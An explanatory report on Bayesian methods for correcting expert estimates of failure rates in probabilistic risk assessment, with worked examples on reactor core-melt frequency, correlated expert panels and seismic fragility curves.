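# Correcting expert risk estimates with Bayesian models of past error

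## Treating an expert's estimate as evidence

Risk analysts often ask experts to estimate quantities that nobody has measured well. With a Bayesian model of expert error, the analyst treats the estimate as a reading from an imperfect gauge. The reading carries information about the true value, but the gauge may consistently read high or low, and its readings also scatter. An analyst who knows how an expert's past estimates erred can correct the next one. Statisticians and nuclear engineers developed the basic methods between the late 1960s and the 1980s, and people who build risk models of advanced AI systems now face the same shortage of measurements.

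Suppose an analyst is studying a valve on the emergency cooling line of a power plant. The valve stays shut for months at a time and must open if the main cooling fails. The analyst needs its failure rate, the share of attempts to open it that fail. Operators have opened it 40 times without trouble, which makes a rate of 1 in 5 very unlikely but barely helps distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. An engineer who has worked on similar valves puts the rate at 1 in 10,000. The analyst must decide what to believe about the valve given that one estimate.

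### Why risk models need experts

The valve matters because its failure rate is an input to a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that computes the chance of an accident from the rates and probabilities of the events that lead to it. Suppose the main cooling fails once in a hundred years, the valve then sticks once in 10,000 demands, and the operators fail to open a bypass by hand one time in ten. Multiplying the three gives one accident of this kind in ten million years. A full PRA adds up the frequencies of many such sequences. Each input is called a node, and an expert's value for it is a node estimate. If the estimate for the valve is too low by a factor of three, the frequency of the whole sequence will be too low by the same factor.

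Experts supply the probabilities for many of the nodes because the events are rare. Bedford and Cooke (2001) write in *Expert opinion*, a chapter of their PRA textbook, that subjective probabilities have been a dominant source of failure data since PRA began. Two early collections of such data were the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 assessment of American reactors, the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), and a 1977 IEEE standard. Both rest on unstructured surveys of expert opinion, and several later databases and safety studies took most of their figures from them. After a few rounds of citation, an expert's judgment can therefore look like observed data.

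Analysts also turn to experts when other sources are missing or too expensive, as Hora and Iman (1989) note in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*. *Methods for the elicitation and use of expert opinion in risk assessment*, a review by the consultancy Pickard, Lowe and Garrick, examined five cases, including component failure rates. It found that most applications relied on the common sense of the people involved, with little help from specialists in eliciting probabilities, but it also found evidence that expert opinion can work well in practice. Regulators still depend on expert opinion, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a manual for eliciting it, *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024).

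### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Before hearing the engineer, the analyst already has some view of the valve, drawn from its design and from records of other valves. The prior is a probability distribution that expresses this view. The likelihood answers another question: if the true rate were x, how probable is it that this expert would say x*? (The asterisk marks a stated value.) Bayes' theorem multiplies the two for every candidate x and rescales the products so that they add up to one. The result is the posterior, the analyst's view after hearing the engineer:

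p(x | x*) ∝ p(x) · p(x* | x)

The bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior expresses what the analyst believes about the valve before seeing the engineer's estimate. The likelihood describes how the engineer's estimates relate to the true value, so the analyst needs some idea of how she errs to specify it.

An invented example shows how much depends on that idea. The rate can take only four values, each roughly three times the one before. Whatever the true rate, the engineer gives her usual answer 40% of the time, an answer one step above or below that 25% of the time each, and an answer two steps above or below 5% of the time each. Her usual answer is a third of the true rate in one version of the example and equal to the true rate in the other. In both versions, she has estimated the rate at 1 in 10,000.

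| True rate | Prior | Likelihood if she usually states a third | Posterior | Likelihood if she has no bias | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100,000 | 20% | 5% | 4% | 25% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40% | 25% | 39% | 40% | 55% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 30% | 40% | 47% | 25% | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 2% |

The analyst initially saw a 40% chance that the valve's rate was 3 in 10,000 or worse. The engineer's answer raises that chance to 57% if she tends to understate, but the same answer lowers it to 28% if she has no bias.

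### Ratios, the lognormal distribution and the error factor

Real rates can take any value above zero, so analysts replace the four rows with a smooth curve. They usually choose the lognormal distribution, in which the natural logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The lognormal covers only positive values and has a long tail towards high ones. It is determined by its median and its error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median (or, equally, the median divided by the 5th percentile). If s is the standard deviation of the logarithm, the error factor equals e^(1.645s). An error factor of 3 corresponds to an s of 0.67, and an error factor of 10 to an s of 1.4.

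The Reactor Safety Study, for example, gave a median frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ core melts (accidents in which the reactor's fuel melts) per reactor-year, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁴. Both percentiles are a factor of 6 from the median, so the error factor is 6. The long upper tail raises the mean to 9 × 10⁻⁵, while the mode, the most probable single value, is only 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. An expert asked for a "best estimate" could honestly give the mode, median or mean, and the mean is six times the mode. The analyst has to find out which one the expert meant before calling any difference an error.

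Errors in small rates should be measured as ratios. Adding 0.0009 to a rate of 1 in 10,000 makes it ten times as large, but adding the same amount to a rate of 1 in 10 increases it by less than one per cent. The natural measure is therefore the log error, ln(x*/x), where x* is the estimate and x is the true value. An estimate of a third of the true value has a log error of −1.10 and an estimate of three times the true value has a log error of +1.10, so underestimates and overestimates by the same factor count equally. Log errors also suit the arithmetic of a PRA, because they add where the model multiplies nodes.

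### Bias and dispersion

An expert's log errors have an average and a spread, which need different corrections. The bias factor, b, is the median ratio of the estimate to the true value. The dispersion, σ, is the standard deviation of the log error. Here are four invented experts, with the range that should contain 90% of their estimates when the true rate is 1 in 10,000, or 10 × 10⁻⁵.

| Expert | b | σ | Nine in ten answers fall between |
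|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0.3 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 16 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Boris | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Clara | 1 | 1.4 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 100 × 10⁻⁵ |
| David | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 × 10⁻⁵ and 20 × 10⁻⁵ |

Boris is always wrong, but an analyst who knows his habit can multiply his figures by five and make them nearly as useful as Anna's. Clara is right on average, so multiplying her figures won't improve them. The analyst can only give them less weight and keep a wide distribution. David's figures need both adjustments. The analyst can't tell these experts apart from a single past estimate, because an estimate that is five times too low is typical of Boris, but Clara's will also be at least that low about one time in eight. The analyst needs a track record, a set of past estimates each paired with the outcome that later became known.

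In this report, b is always the estimate divided by the truth. Some papers divide the truth by the estimate instead, so a bias of 5 in those papers is converted to a b of 0.2 here. A b below 1 means that the expert usually gives too low a number, and dividing the estimate by b corrects the bias.

### Choosing, combining and correcting

Discussions of expert judgment often conflate three tasks. One is choosing the experts, which happens before anyone gives an estimate. The method Hora and Iman describe, developed for a large reactor risk study called NUREG-1150, calls for a panel with diverse opinions and for training that warns its members about common errors of judgment.

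Several experts' estimates can be combined into one through discussion or by formula. Ouchi (2004), in *A Literature Review on the Use of Expert Opinion in Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, reports general agreement that formulas give more accurate results. The simplest formula is a plain average. The best-known refinement, by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, weights experts by their scores on questions with known answers.

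Correcting an expert's estimate changes the stated number. Averaging can't remove the error when all the experts err in the same direction. If five engineers each state a third of the true rate, every weighted average of their answers is also a third of the true rate, and their close agreement will make the wrong figure seem reliable.

### From Morris to the core-melt dispute

The Bayesian treatment of experts began with the problem of combining their opinions. Winkler (1968), in *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, considered a decision maker who knows little about a quantity, consults several experts and must merge their distributions into one before starting a Bayesian analysis. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, made the experts part of the analysis itself. The decision maker expresses what he knows about an expert as probabilities, then uses Bayes'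 theorem to work out how far the expert's opinion should change his own.

Morris (1977), in *Combining Expert Judgments*, proved that if a single expert is calibrated, so that the decision maker can take her distribution at face value, he should multiply it by his own prior and rescale. For an uncalibrated expert, Morris proposed that the decision maker first use his own judgment to calibrate her distribution. Dennis Lindley, Simon French and Winkler developed the approach in the following years, mostly with normally distributed errors because, as Ouchi notes, these were practical to work with.

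Bayesian models of expert error assume that the expert reports honestly. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) contrasts this approach with game theory, where experts may shade their messages to influence a decision. The Bayesian models treat the expert as a mechanism that generates data, so they would handle a steady slant from self-interest like any other bias. But the correction can fail if the expert responds to it. For example, an engineer who learns that the analyst triples her figures can divide them by three before reporting them.

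Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, applied the idea to nuclear risk. They built a prior for the frequency of core melts from 310 reactor-years of American operation without one, counting a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant as 0.03 of a melt. They then treated the Reactor Safety Study's estimate as an expert's opinion. Its most probable value was 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. After considering criticisms of the study, they judged this value most likely ten times too low, a bias factor of about 0.1, so the likelihood peaked at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.

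Harry Martz, a statistician at Los Alamos, objected that Apostolakis and Mosleh had the method backwards. He argued in *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method for Reactor Core Melt Frequency* (1979) that opinion belongs in the prior and observed data in the likelihood. Apostolakis and Mosleh replied in *Reply to "On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method for Reactor Core Melt Frequency"* (1979) that Bayes' theorem admits any new evidence, and that for rare events the evidence will almost always be expert opinion. They also rejected the idea that data are free of judgment. The regulator had counted one failure of reactors' emergency shutdown systems in 7,908 trials, while the electricity industry's research institute, in one reading, counted no failures in 114,332 tests.

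They had the better case on the principle, because the posterior is a product and doesn't depend on which factor is called the "prior". Putting the expert's estimate in the likelihood has a practical advantage, because her bias can then be modeled separately. When Martz fitted a prior directly to the study's published percentiles, he took them at face value, and 310 reactor-years without an event were too few to shift the result. To account for the critics' objections, he had to change the expert's numbers before he started the calculation.

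Easterling (1980), in *Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency*, noticed that the posterior peaked at 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, almost back at the figure that the analysts had just called ten times too low. To find the cause, he translated the likelihood and the prior into imaginary data. The likelihood was equivalent to one core melt in 6,667 reactor-years. The prior was equivalent to minus 0.88 core melts in 120 reactor-years, so it cancelled most of that single melt. The prior also gave a 5% chance to frequencies below one melt in about thirteen trillion reactor-years, which 310 reactor-years of experience could not support. Pooling the 0.03 melts in 310 reactor-years with the likelihood's data would have left the peak at about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.

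In *Reply to "Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency"* (1980), Apostolakis and Mosleh conceded that their prior had been too strong on the low side. This had less effect on the upper end of the distribution, which matters most for safety. Their 95th percentile was 5 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ in Martz and Easterling's version. They also argued that the exchange had shown the method was useful, since its explicit assumptions had let Martz and Easterling say exactly where they disagreed. That is fair, though the explicit assumptions had not kept the first result from being badly off at its peak.

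In *The Assessment of Probability Distributions from Expert Opinions*, Mosleh and Apostolakis (1986) used a more general likelihood, with terms for random scatter, systematic bias and dependence between estimates. They applied it to the probability that equipment fails in an earthquake. The analyst still estimated each expert's bias and accuracy from personal belief, as with the factor of ten in 1979.

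## The multiplicative error model for one expert

When an analyst consults a single expert, one equation connects the node estimate with the true value:

ln x* = ln x + ln b + ε

As before, x* is the stated value, x the true value and b the bias factor. The last term, ε, is the scatter left after correcting for the bias, and is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Without the logarithms, the equation is x* = x · b · e^ε, so the errors multiply the true value. An expert with b = 0.5 and σ = 1 typically states half the true value, and nine in ten of her estimates fall between about 0.1 and 2.6 times the true value.

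According to Forrester's *The Quality of Expert Judgment* (2005), Ali Mosleh used this logarithmic form in 1981. In 1986, he and Apostolakis proposed it alongside an additive model, x* = x + e, in which the error e is a difference rather than a ratio.

### Ratios and differences

The additive model works badly for small failure rates. Suppose an engineer estimates that a standby pump's failure rate is 0.001 per demand, and the analyst assumes normal additive errors with a standard deviation of 0.001. A true rate of 0.01 would then be nine standard deviations away, which is practically impossible. With multiplicative errors, no bias and a σ of 1, an estimate would be at least ten times too low about once in a hundred times. The additive model also puts about a sixth of the probability below zero, although a failure rate can't be negative. If the analyst widens the distribution enough to make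 0.01 plausible, nearly half of the probability falls below zero.

Differences measure error better than ratios when a quantity's zero point is arbitrary, as with temperature. Shirazi (2009), in *Data-Informed Calibration and Aggregation of Expert Judgment in a Bayesian Framework*, considers a forecast of 78°F for a day that reaches 85°F. The ratio of forecast to outcome is 0.92 in Fahrenheit but 0.87 in Celsius for the same error. Shirazi accepts such discrepancies as noise in a large collection of errors from many fields, but an analyst correcting a single weather forecaster would do better to subtract the forecaster's usual error in degrees.

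The model must also record whether each error was an overestimate or an underestimate. Forrester collected published expert errors as absolute percentages, which omit the direction. The resulting formula treats every error as an overestimate, so it always puts the true value below the stated one. An analyst who applied it to the pump would lower the engineer's estimate of 0.001 even if the engineer habitually understated failure rates.

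### Combining the estimate with the prior

Suppose that the analyst's prior for x is lognormal, with median m and a standard deviation of τ on the log scale. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood means adding their logarithms. Apart from a constant, the log of the posterior density of ln x is

−(ln x − ln(x*/b))² / 2σ² − (ln x − ln m)² / 2τ²

The first term comes from the likelihood and lowers the density of values far from x*/b, the estimate after correction for bias. The second does the same for values far from the prior median. Each term is a downward parabola in ln x, and two such parabolas add up to a third, so the posterior is lognormal too. Its width and center follow from the precisions, where the precision of a normal distribution is one divided by its variance. The precisions add:

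1/v = 1/σ² + 1/τ²

where v is the posterior variance of ln x. The center is an average of the two logs, weighted by precision:

ln(posterior median) = w · ln(x*/b) + (1 − w) · ln m, with w = (1/σ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

For the pump, let the engineer's b be 0.5 and her σ be 1. The analyst's prior has a median of 0.01 and a τ of 2, which gives a 90% range from 0.0004 to 0.27. This is a very vague prior. The calculation then runs as follows:

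- Dividing 0.001 by 0.5 gives a corrected estimate of 0.002.
- The estimate has a precision of 1 and the prior has a precision of 0.25, so w = 1/1.25 = 0.8.
- The log of the posterior median is 0.8 × ln 0.002 + 0.2 × ln 0.01 = −5.89, which makes the median 0.0028.
- The posterior variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so the standard deviation is 0.89 and the error factor is e^(1.645 × 0.89), or about 4.4.
- Dividing and multiplying the median by 4.4 gives a 90% range of about 0.0006 to 0.012.

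The engineer's own figure falls within the range but near its lower end. If the analyst had assumed no bias, the median would have been 0.0016. Doubling the estimate to correct for bias raises the median by a factor of only 1.7, because the prior has a fifth of the weight. The posterior mean, which an analyst needs to compute the expected number of accidents, is 0.0041, about four times the engineer's figure.

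A small error in the likelihood can undo the correction. In Shirazi's version of the lognormal density, the factor in front of the exponential contains 1/x*, which is the same for every candidate x and so cancels when the posterior is normalized. An analyst who writes 1/x instead, as in the formula for the prior, will get a median of 0.0012 for the pump.

### Less reliable experts and uncertain bias

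A larger σ shifts weight from the estimate to the prior. The table keeps everything else in the pump example fixed.

| σ | Weight on the estimate | Posterior median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.0022 | 0.0010 to 0.0049 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.0028 | 0.0006 to 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.0045 | 0.0004 to 0.046 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.0072 | 0.0004 to 0.14 |
| No estimate | 0 | 0.010 | 0.0004 to 0.27 |

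*Evidence and Estimation*, a lecture from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's course on PRA, describes the two extremes. An expert with no bias and a σ of zero is perfect, and the analyst adopts her number. An expert with an infinite σ is "completely non-expert", and her answer leaves the prior unchanged. In the pump example, raising σ from 1 to 2 widens the range almost entirely at the top and triples the mean, from 0.0041 to 0.012. Trusting a reassuring estimate less can therefore raise the calculated risk considerably, even when the assumed bias stays the same.

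Analysts seldom know b exactly either. Shirazi therefore averages the likelihood over the values that the error parameters might take. If the uncertainty about ln b is normal with standard deviation s, this only requires replacing σ² with σ² + s². Suppose the analyst's median for b is still 0.5 but s is 1, so b could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.6. The weight on the engineer's estimate then falls to 0.67, the posterior median rises to 0.0034, and the 90% range widens to 0.0005 to 0.023.

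The same calculation also changes the analyst's view of the engineer. With a prior median of 0.01 and a b of 0.5, the analyst expected her to say about 0.005, but she said 0.001. Bayes' theorem divides this gap in proportion to the variances, attributing two thirds of it to the pump being better than expected, one sixth to a lower b and one sixth to scatter. The analyst's median for b drops from 0.5 to 0.38. If the prior for the pump was wrong, this new estimate of b will be wrong too, so it is safer to estimate b from questions with known answers.

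For a single node, doubt about b and ordinary scatter have the same effect on the posterior. Their effects differ when one expert supplies several nodes. If the PRA multiplies three of the engineer's estimates, her scatter partly cancels, but an error in the assumed b enters three times in the same direction. With σ and s both equal to 1 and the priors ignored, the log error of the product has a standard deviation of √(3 + 9), or 3.5, and an error factor of about 300. An analyst who widened each node but then treated the three as independent would get a standard deviation of √6, or 2.4, and an error factor of 56.

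### Where the lognormal form fails

The lognormal has no upper limit, but a probability can't exceed 1. If an expert with a b of 0.5 says that operators will fail at some task with probability 0.9, dividing that estimate by b gives 1.8. Even the pump's prior has about 1% of its weight above 1, though updating on the engineer's low estimate removes practically all of that. Frequencies per year don't have this problem, since an event can happen more than once a year.

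Ratios of failure probabilities also understate differences near 1. A failure probability of 0.99 is only 10% higher than one of 0.9, but the chances of success, 0.01 and 0.1, differ by a factor of ten. An analyst can avoid both problems by working with the odds, p/(1 − p). Doubling the odds turns 0.9 into 0.947 and 0.001 into almost exactly 0.002, so for rare failures the correction is nearly the same as doubling the probability.

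An expert may insist that a failure cannot happen, which implies a rate of zero. Zero has no logarithm, so the model can't use this estimate, and the analyst has to go back and ask the expert how small a rate she would still consider possible.

The normal distribution for ε works poorly when the expert's estimate is far from the prior. If the engineer had said one in a million, the posterior median would have been 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, with a 90% range from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.8 × 10⁻⁵. This range excludes both the corrected estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and the prior median of 0.01. These two values can hardly both be right, yet the posterior's error factor is still 4.4, the same as if they had agreed. An analyst would suspect that the engineer had misunderstood the question or given a rate per hour. A distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's t, allows for such mistakes, but the analyst must then compute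 the posterior numerically.

### The 1979 core-melt study

Apostolakis and Mosleh instead used a gamma distribution when they treated the Reactor Safety Study as an expert. For a core-melt frequency λ, the gamma density is proportional to λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ). It is convenient for counts of events, because observing n events in T reactor-years adds n to α and T to β.

Apostolakis and Mosleh based their prior on the 310 reactor-years of American operation. No core had melted in that time, but a count of zero would have ignored near misses. The worst was the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, which a review for the regulator later ranked second only to the Three Mile Island accident among events between 1969 and 1979, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. Counting the fire as 0.03 of a melt gave an average frequency of 0.03/310, or about 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and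 they wanted a prior with that mean. They set the 99th percentile at 1.5 × 10⁻², since a frequency that high would have had only about a 1% chance of producing no melts in 310 reactor-years.

The gamma distribution they chose, with α = 0.12 and β = 120, matched this percentile but had a mean of 10⁻³, ten times their target. Easterling explains that they therefore thought the prior was conservative. But the high mean came from a long upper tail, and half of the prior's weight lay below 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, roughly the Reactor Safety Study's most probable value.

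Apostolakis and Mosleh based the likelihood on the study's estimate and the views of its critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Environmental Protection Agency. They used the criticisms to justify treating the study's most probable value as ten times too low and to decide how widely to spread the likelihood around the corrected value. The resulting likelihood was proportional to λe^(−6667λ), which peaks at 1/6667, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying it by the prior gave a posterior proportional to λ^0.12 e^(−6787λ).

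The table gives all the distributions in core melts per 100,000 reactor-years. The second row shows the likelihood alone, rescaled to add up to one, and the last row shows the version Martz and Easterling preferred.

| Distribution | 5th percentile | Peak | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | 0.83 | 1.5 | 5 | 9 | 30 |
| Study corrected for its critics | 5.3 | 15 | 25 | 30 | 71 |
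| Apostolakis and Mosleh's posterior | 1.0 | 1.8 | 12 | 17 | 50 |
| Martz and Easterling's posterior | 5.1 | 14 | 24 | 29 | 68 |

The correction was milder than "ten times too low" implies, because the factor of ten applied only to the peak of the likelihood. Between the first two rows, the median rises by a factor of 5, the mean by 3.3 and the 95th percentile by 2.4. The likelihood was also lopsided. It had a quarter of its peak height at the study's original value of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, but only about a thousandth at 1.5 × 10⁻³. In effect, the analysts made the data they were treating as testimony 200 times more probable if the study was right than if it was a hundred times too low. A lognormal likelihood with the same peak would have made the data equally probable in both cases. Easterling called the treatment of the critics an "optimistic rendering", and these figures support him.

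The prior then removed about half of the remaining correction, and the final median was 2.4 times the Reactor Safety Study's. Norman Rasmussen, the engineer who had directed that study, cited the new analysis before Congress in February 1979 to support the study's results. Easterling objected to this use. Apostolakis and Mosleh replied that Rasmussen had quoted only their 95th percentile and had told Congress that other analysts might have made different subjective judgments.

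### Does the model only move the subjectivity?

Nobody had measured the factor of ten or the spread around it. A skeptic can object that an analyst who used to adjust an expert's number by feel now adjusts b by feel, and that the equations only make the result look more scientific.

The result depends heavily on b. In a simple test that pools the data as Easterling did and keeps the likelihood's shape fixed, the answer peaks at 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ if the analyst takes the study's peak at face value (b = 1), at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ if b is 0.1, and at 1.1 × 10⁻³ if b is 0.01. The peak therefore changes almost in inverse proportion to b, which expresses the analyst's opinion of the study. The weight given to the fire matters far less. With b at 0.1, counting the fire as 0.3 of a melt moves the peak only to 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, and ignoring it gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁴.

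The skeptic is right about where the answer came from. Apostolakis and Mosleh themselves wrote that the prior and the likelihood are both subjective. They held that "coherence is objectivity", meaning that an analyst is objective if the stated beliefs obey the rules of probability and others can inspect them. This standard is too weak, because two analysts can both be coherent and still reach answers that differ by a factor of ten if one uses a b of 1 and the other a b of 0.1. Coherence is also harder to achieve than it looks. Apostolakis and Mosleh admitted that they had neglected to check the posterior against their earlier statement that the study was ten times too low, which might have exposed the faulty prior.

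The proposed alternative still requires judgment. Martz had to make the same adjustment for the critics' views, but in the prior. Apostolakis and Mosleh pointed out that even his treatment of the operating record relied on the usual formula for counts, which assumes a constant rate of core melts, although plants differ and licensing rules had changed. In their earlier reply to Martz, they had also argued against counting the accident at Three Mile Island as just another data point, so someone has to decide what such an event implies about other reactors.

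An explicit b describes the expert, so it should carry over to her other estimates of the same kind. An analyst who thinks the Reactor Safety Study understated core melts tenfold has to say whether it also understated pipe breaks, and by how much. With an informal adjustment, the analyst can raise one number and leave the next alone without giving a reason. A separate b also makes double-counted evidence easier to notice. If the Browns Ferry fire had influenced the critics, for example, it would have affected both the prior and the likelihood in 1979.

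These advantages depend on the analyst showing what happens under other values of b and σ. Apostolakis and Mosleh regretted in 1980 that they had published a single posterior without a sensitivity study, and their 1986 paper included a series of them. Sensitivity studies show how much the choice of values matters, but not which values are right. Forrester found that analysts generally chose both the form of the likelihood and its parameters with little or no empirical evidence. The regulator's lecture defines σ as a "measure of confidence in expert", which describes the analyst's attitude. If σ instead describes how the expert's estimates scatter around the truth, past estimates with known outcomes can show that the analyst's choice is wrong.

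## Several experts and the errors they share

Analysts usually consult several experts in the hope that their errors will cancel. For a panel of n experts, the error model has one equation per expert:

ln xᵢ* = ln x + ln bᵢ + εᵢ

Each expert i has their own estimate, bias factor and scatter, and the scatter has a standard deviation of σᵢ. The true value x is the same in every equation. How much a larger panel helps depends mostly on whether the experts' errors are related.

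### Independent errors

If the errors are independent, the analyst multiplies the experts' likelihoods together, and the posterior is again lognormal. With a flat prior, which makes all values of ln x equally probable, the median and the log variance v are

ln(posterior median) = Σ wᵢ · ln(xᵢ*/bᵢ), with wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σⱼ²)

v = 1 / Σ(1/σⱼ²)

Ouchi credits this model to Mosleh and Apostolakis's 1986 paper. If the analyst's prior isn't flat, the analyst counts as one more expert, with no bias, an estimate of m and a standard deviation of τ.

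If every expert has the same σ, each weight is 1/n. The posterior median is then the geometric mean of the bias-corrected estimates (the nth root of their product), and v is σ²/n.

Suppose three engineers put the standby pump's failure rate at 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.004, and each has a b of 0.5 and a σ of 1. The corrected estimates are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.008, and their geometric mean is 0.0025. The standard deviation is 1/√3, or 0.58, which gives an error factor of 2.6. With only one engineer, the error factor would be 5.2.

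The width of this posterior doesn't depend on how far apart the answers are. If the engineers had said 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.2, the formula would have given the same median and the same error factor. An analyst who saw those answers should conclude that σ is much larger than 1, but σ is fixed in this model, so the answers can't change it.

### Correlated errors

Experts who trained together or use the same techniques tend to make the same mistakes. Formal elicitation can add to the problem. Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* that the formal protocols give every expert the same quantitative evidence before anyone answers.

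Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two experts. The variance of the sum of n errors consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error, which is also the posterior variance under a flat prior:

v = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ten experts, a σ of 1 and a ρ of 0.5, v is 0.55 and the error factor is 3.4. If the experts were independent, v would be 0.1 and the error factor would be 1.7.

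The panel is as informative as σ²/v = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. In this example, that is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ.

| Experts on the panel | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.25 |

If the correlation between experts' errors, ρ, is 0.5, the ten experts provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Adding a thousand similar experts would raise that number to just under 2, while adding one equally reliable expert whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise it to 2.8.

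Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, measured correlations between experts' errors in panels run by Delft University of Technology, using questions with known answers. They recorded whether each expert's median was above or below the truth, then correlated these records between experts. In a panel of eight on the dispersion of material from nuclear accidents, the correlation averaged 0.55 and ranged from 0.23 to 0.76 across pairs. All eight medians were on the same side of the truth for 10 of the 23 questions. If the experts had erred independently, this would have happened on about one question at most. Among five investment managers who forecast Dutch office rents, the correlation averaged 0.32.

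These figures probably understate ρ, because they don't account for the size of each error. If the log errors are normally distributed and unbiased, a correlation of 0.55 between their signs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76 between the log errors themselves. The eight dispersion experts would then have been equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones.

Kallen and Cooke rejected independence in only 12 of the 26 panels they tested, and they suggested that dependence may be weaker than many people expect. But they noticed that most of the rejections came from panels with many questions. They rejected independence in 11 of the 12 panels with at least 15 questions and in only one of the 14 with fewer. The panels with fewer questions probably had too little data for the test to detect dependence.

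When correlated experts differ in reliability, the best weight for the less reliable one can be negative. Suppose Anna has a σ of 0.5, Clara has a σ of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The formula gives Anna a weight of 4/3 and Clara a weight of −1/3. If Anna's corrected estimate is 0.002 and Clara's is 0.004, the posterior median is 0.0016, below both. Clara tends to err in the same direction as Anna, but by more, so her higher figure suggests that Anna's is also too high. This reasoning is sound, but it relies on knowing ρ quite precisely. At a ρ of 0.5, Clara's weight would be zero, and at 0.3 it would be positive. An analyst who has only guessed ρ would do better to rule out negative weights.

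### A bias common to the whole panel

A correlation coefficient doesn't detect a constant bias, because it compares each error with the expert's own average error. Engineers who all learned from the same handbook might understate every failure rate by a factor of three, and their errors would still have a ρ of zero if the remaining scatter were independent.

To include this possibility, let every expert have the same b, and let s be the standard deviation of the analyst's uncertainty about ln b. With independent scatter, the posterior variance becomes

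v = s² + σ²/n

Adding experts reduces the second term but leaves the first unchanged, so v can never fall below s². With an s of 0.7 and a σ of 1, the error factor is 7.4 for one expert, 3.5 for ten and 3.2 for a hundred or more.

For a single question, an s² of 0.5 and an independent variance of 0.5 per expert give the same posterior variance as a σ of 1 and a ρ of 0.5. As with one expert's uncertain b, the shared bias causes more error than scatter does once the panel estimates many nodes.

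The experts' agreement gives no information about their shared bias. Dividing one expert's estimate by another's cancels the true rate x and the shared bias b, leaving only the scatter between the experts. Ten engineers whose answers all lie between 0.0005 and 0.002 agree equally well whether the true rate is 0.001 or 0.01. A strong prior may make the analyst suspicious of the estimates, but the analyst needs outcomes to tell whether the panel or the prior is wrong.

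Agreement among experts can also make the analyst overconfident. In the example with ten experts and a ρ of 0.5, the answers scatter around their average with a standard deviation of only 0.71, because the shared error moves them all together. An analyst who takes 0.71 as σ and assumes independence will calculate an error factor of 1.4 instead of the correct 3.4.

### Earthquakes and the 1986 model

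Seismic risk studies had to deal with both kinds of shared error. They use fragility curves, which give the probability that a component fails at each level of earthquake stress. Test data are scarce because laboratories rarely load components to failure under earthquake conditions.

George and Mensing (1981), in *Using Subjective Percentiles and Test Data for Estimating Fragility Functions*, describe a survey sent to 253 experts for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Forty of them returned 120 questionnaires on 31 categories of component. For the failure modes they considered most likely, the respondents estimated the stress at which 10%, 50% and 90% of the components in a category would fail. George and Mensing treated all these percentiles as independent estimates, though they called this doubtful. When they combined the answers with test data, they also assumed that the average opinion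 of all experts was unbiased, which amounts to setting s to zero.

Mosleh and Apostolakis made neither assumption in 1986. Their method also takes percentile estimates from several experts. For a lognormal fragility curve with median strength A and log standard deviation β, a model of this kind can be written as

ln aᵢ*(q) = ln A + z(q) · β + ln bᵢ + εᵢ(q)

Here aᵢ*(q) is expert i's estimate of the qth percentile, and z(q) is −1.28, 0 and 1.28 for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, respectively. Bayes' theorem gives a joint distribution for A and β, and therefore a family of possible curves.

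The model includes dependence among one expert's estimates. An engineer who overrates a component's median strength will probably overrate its 10th and 90th percentiles too, which moves her curve sideways without changing its shape much. If the analyst ignores a correlation of 0.8 between the engineer's errors and fits the curve by simple averages, as George and Mensing did, the calculated uncertainty about A will be too small by a factor of 1.6, and the uncertainty about β will be too large by a factor of 2.2.

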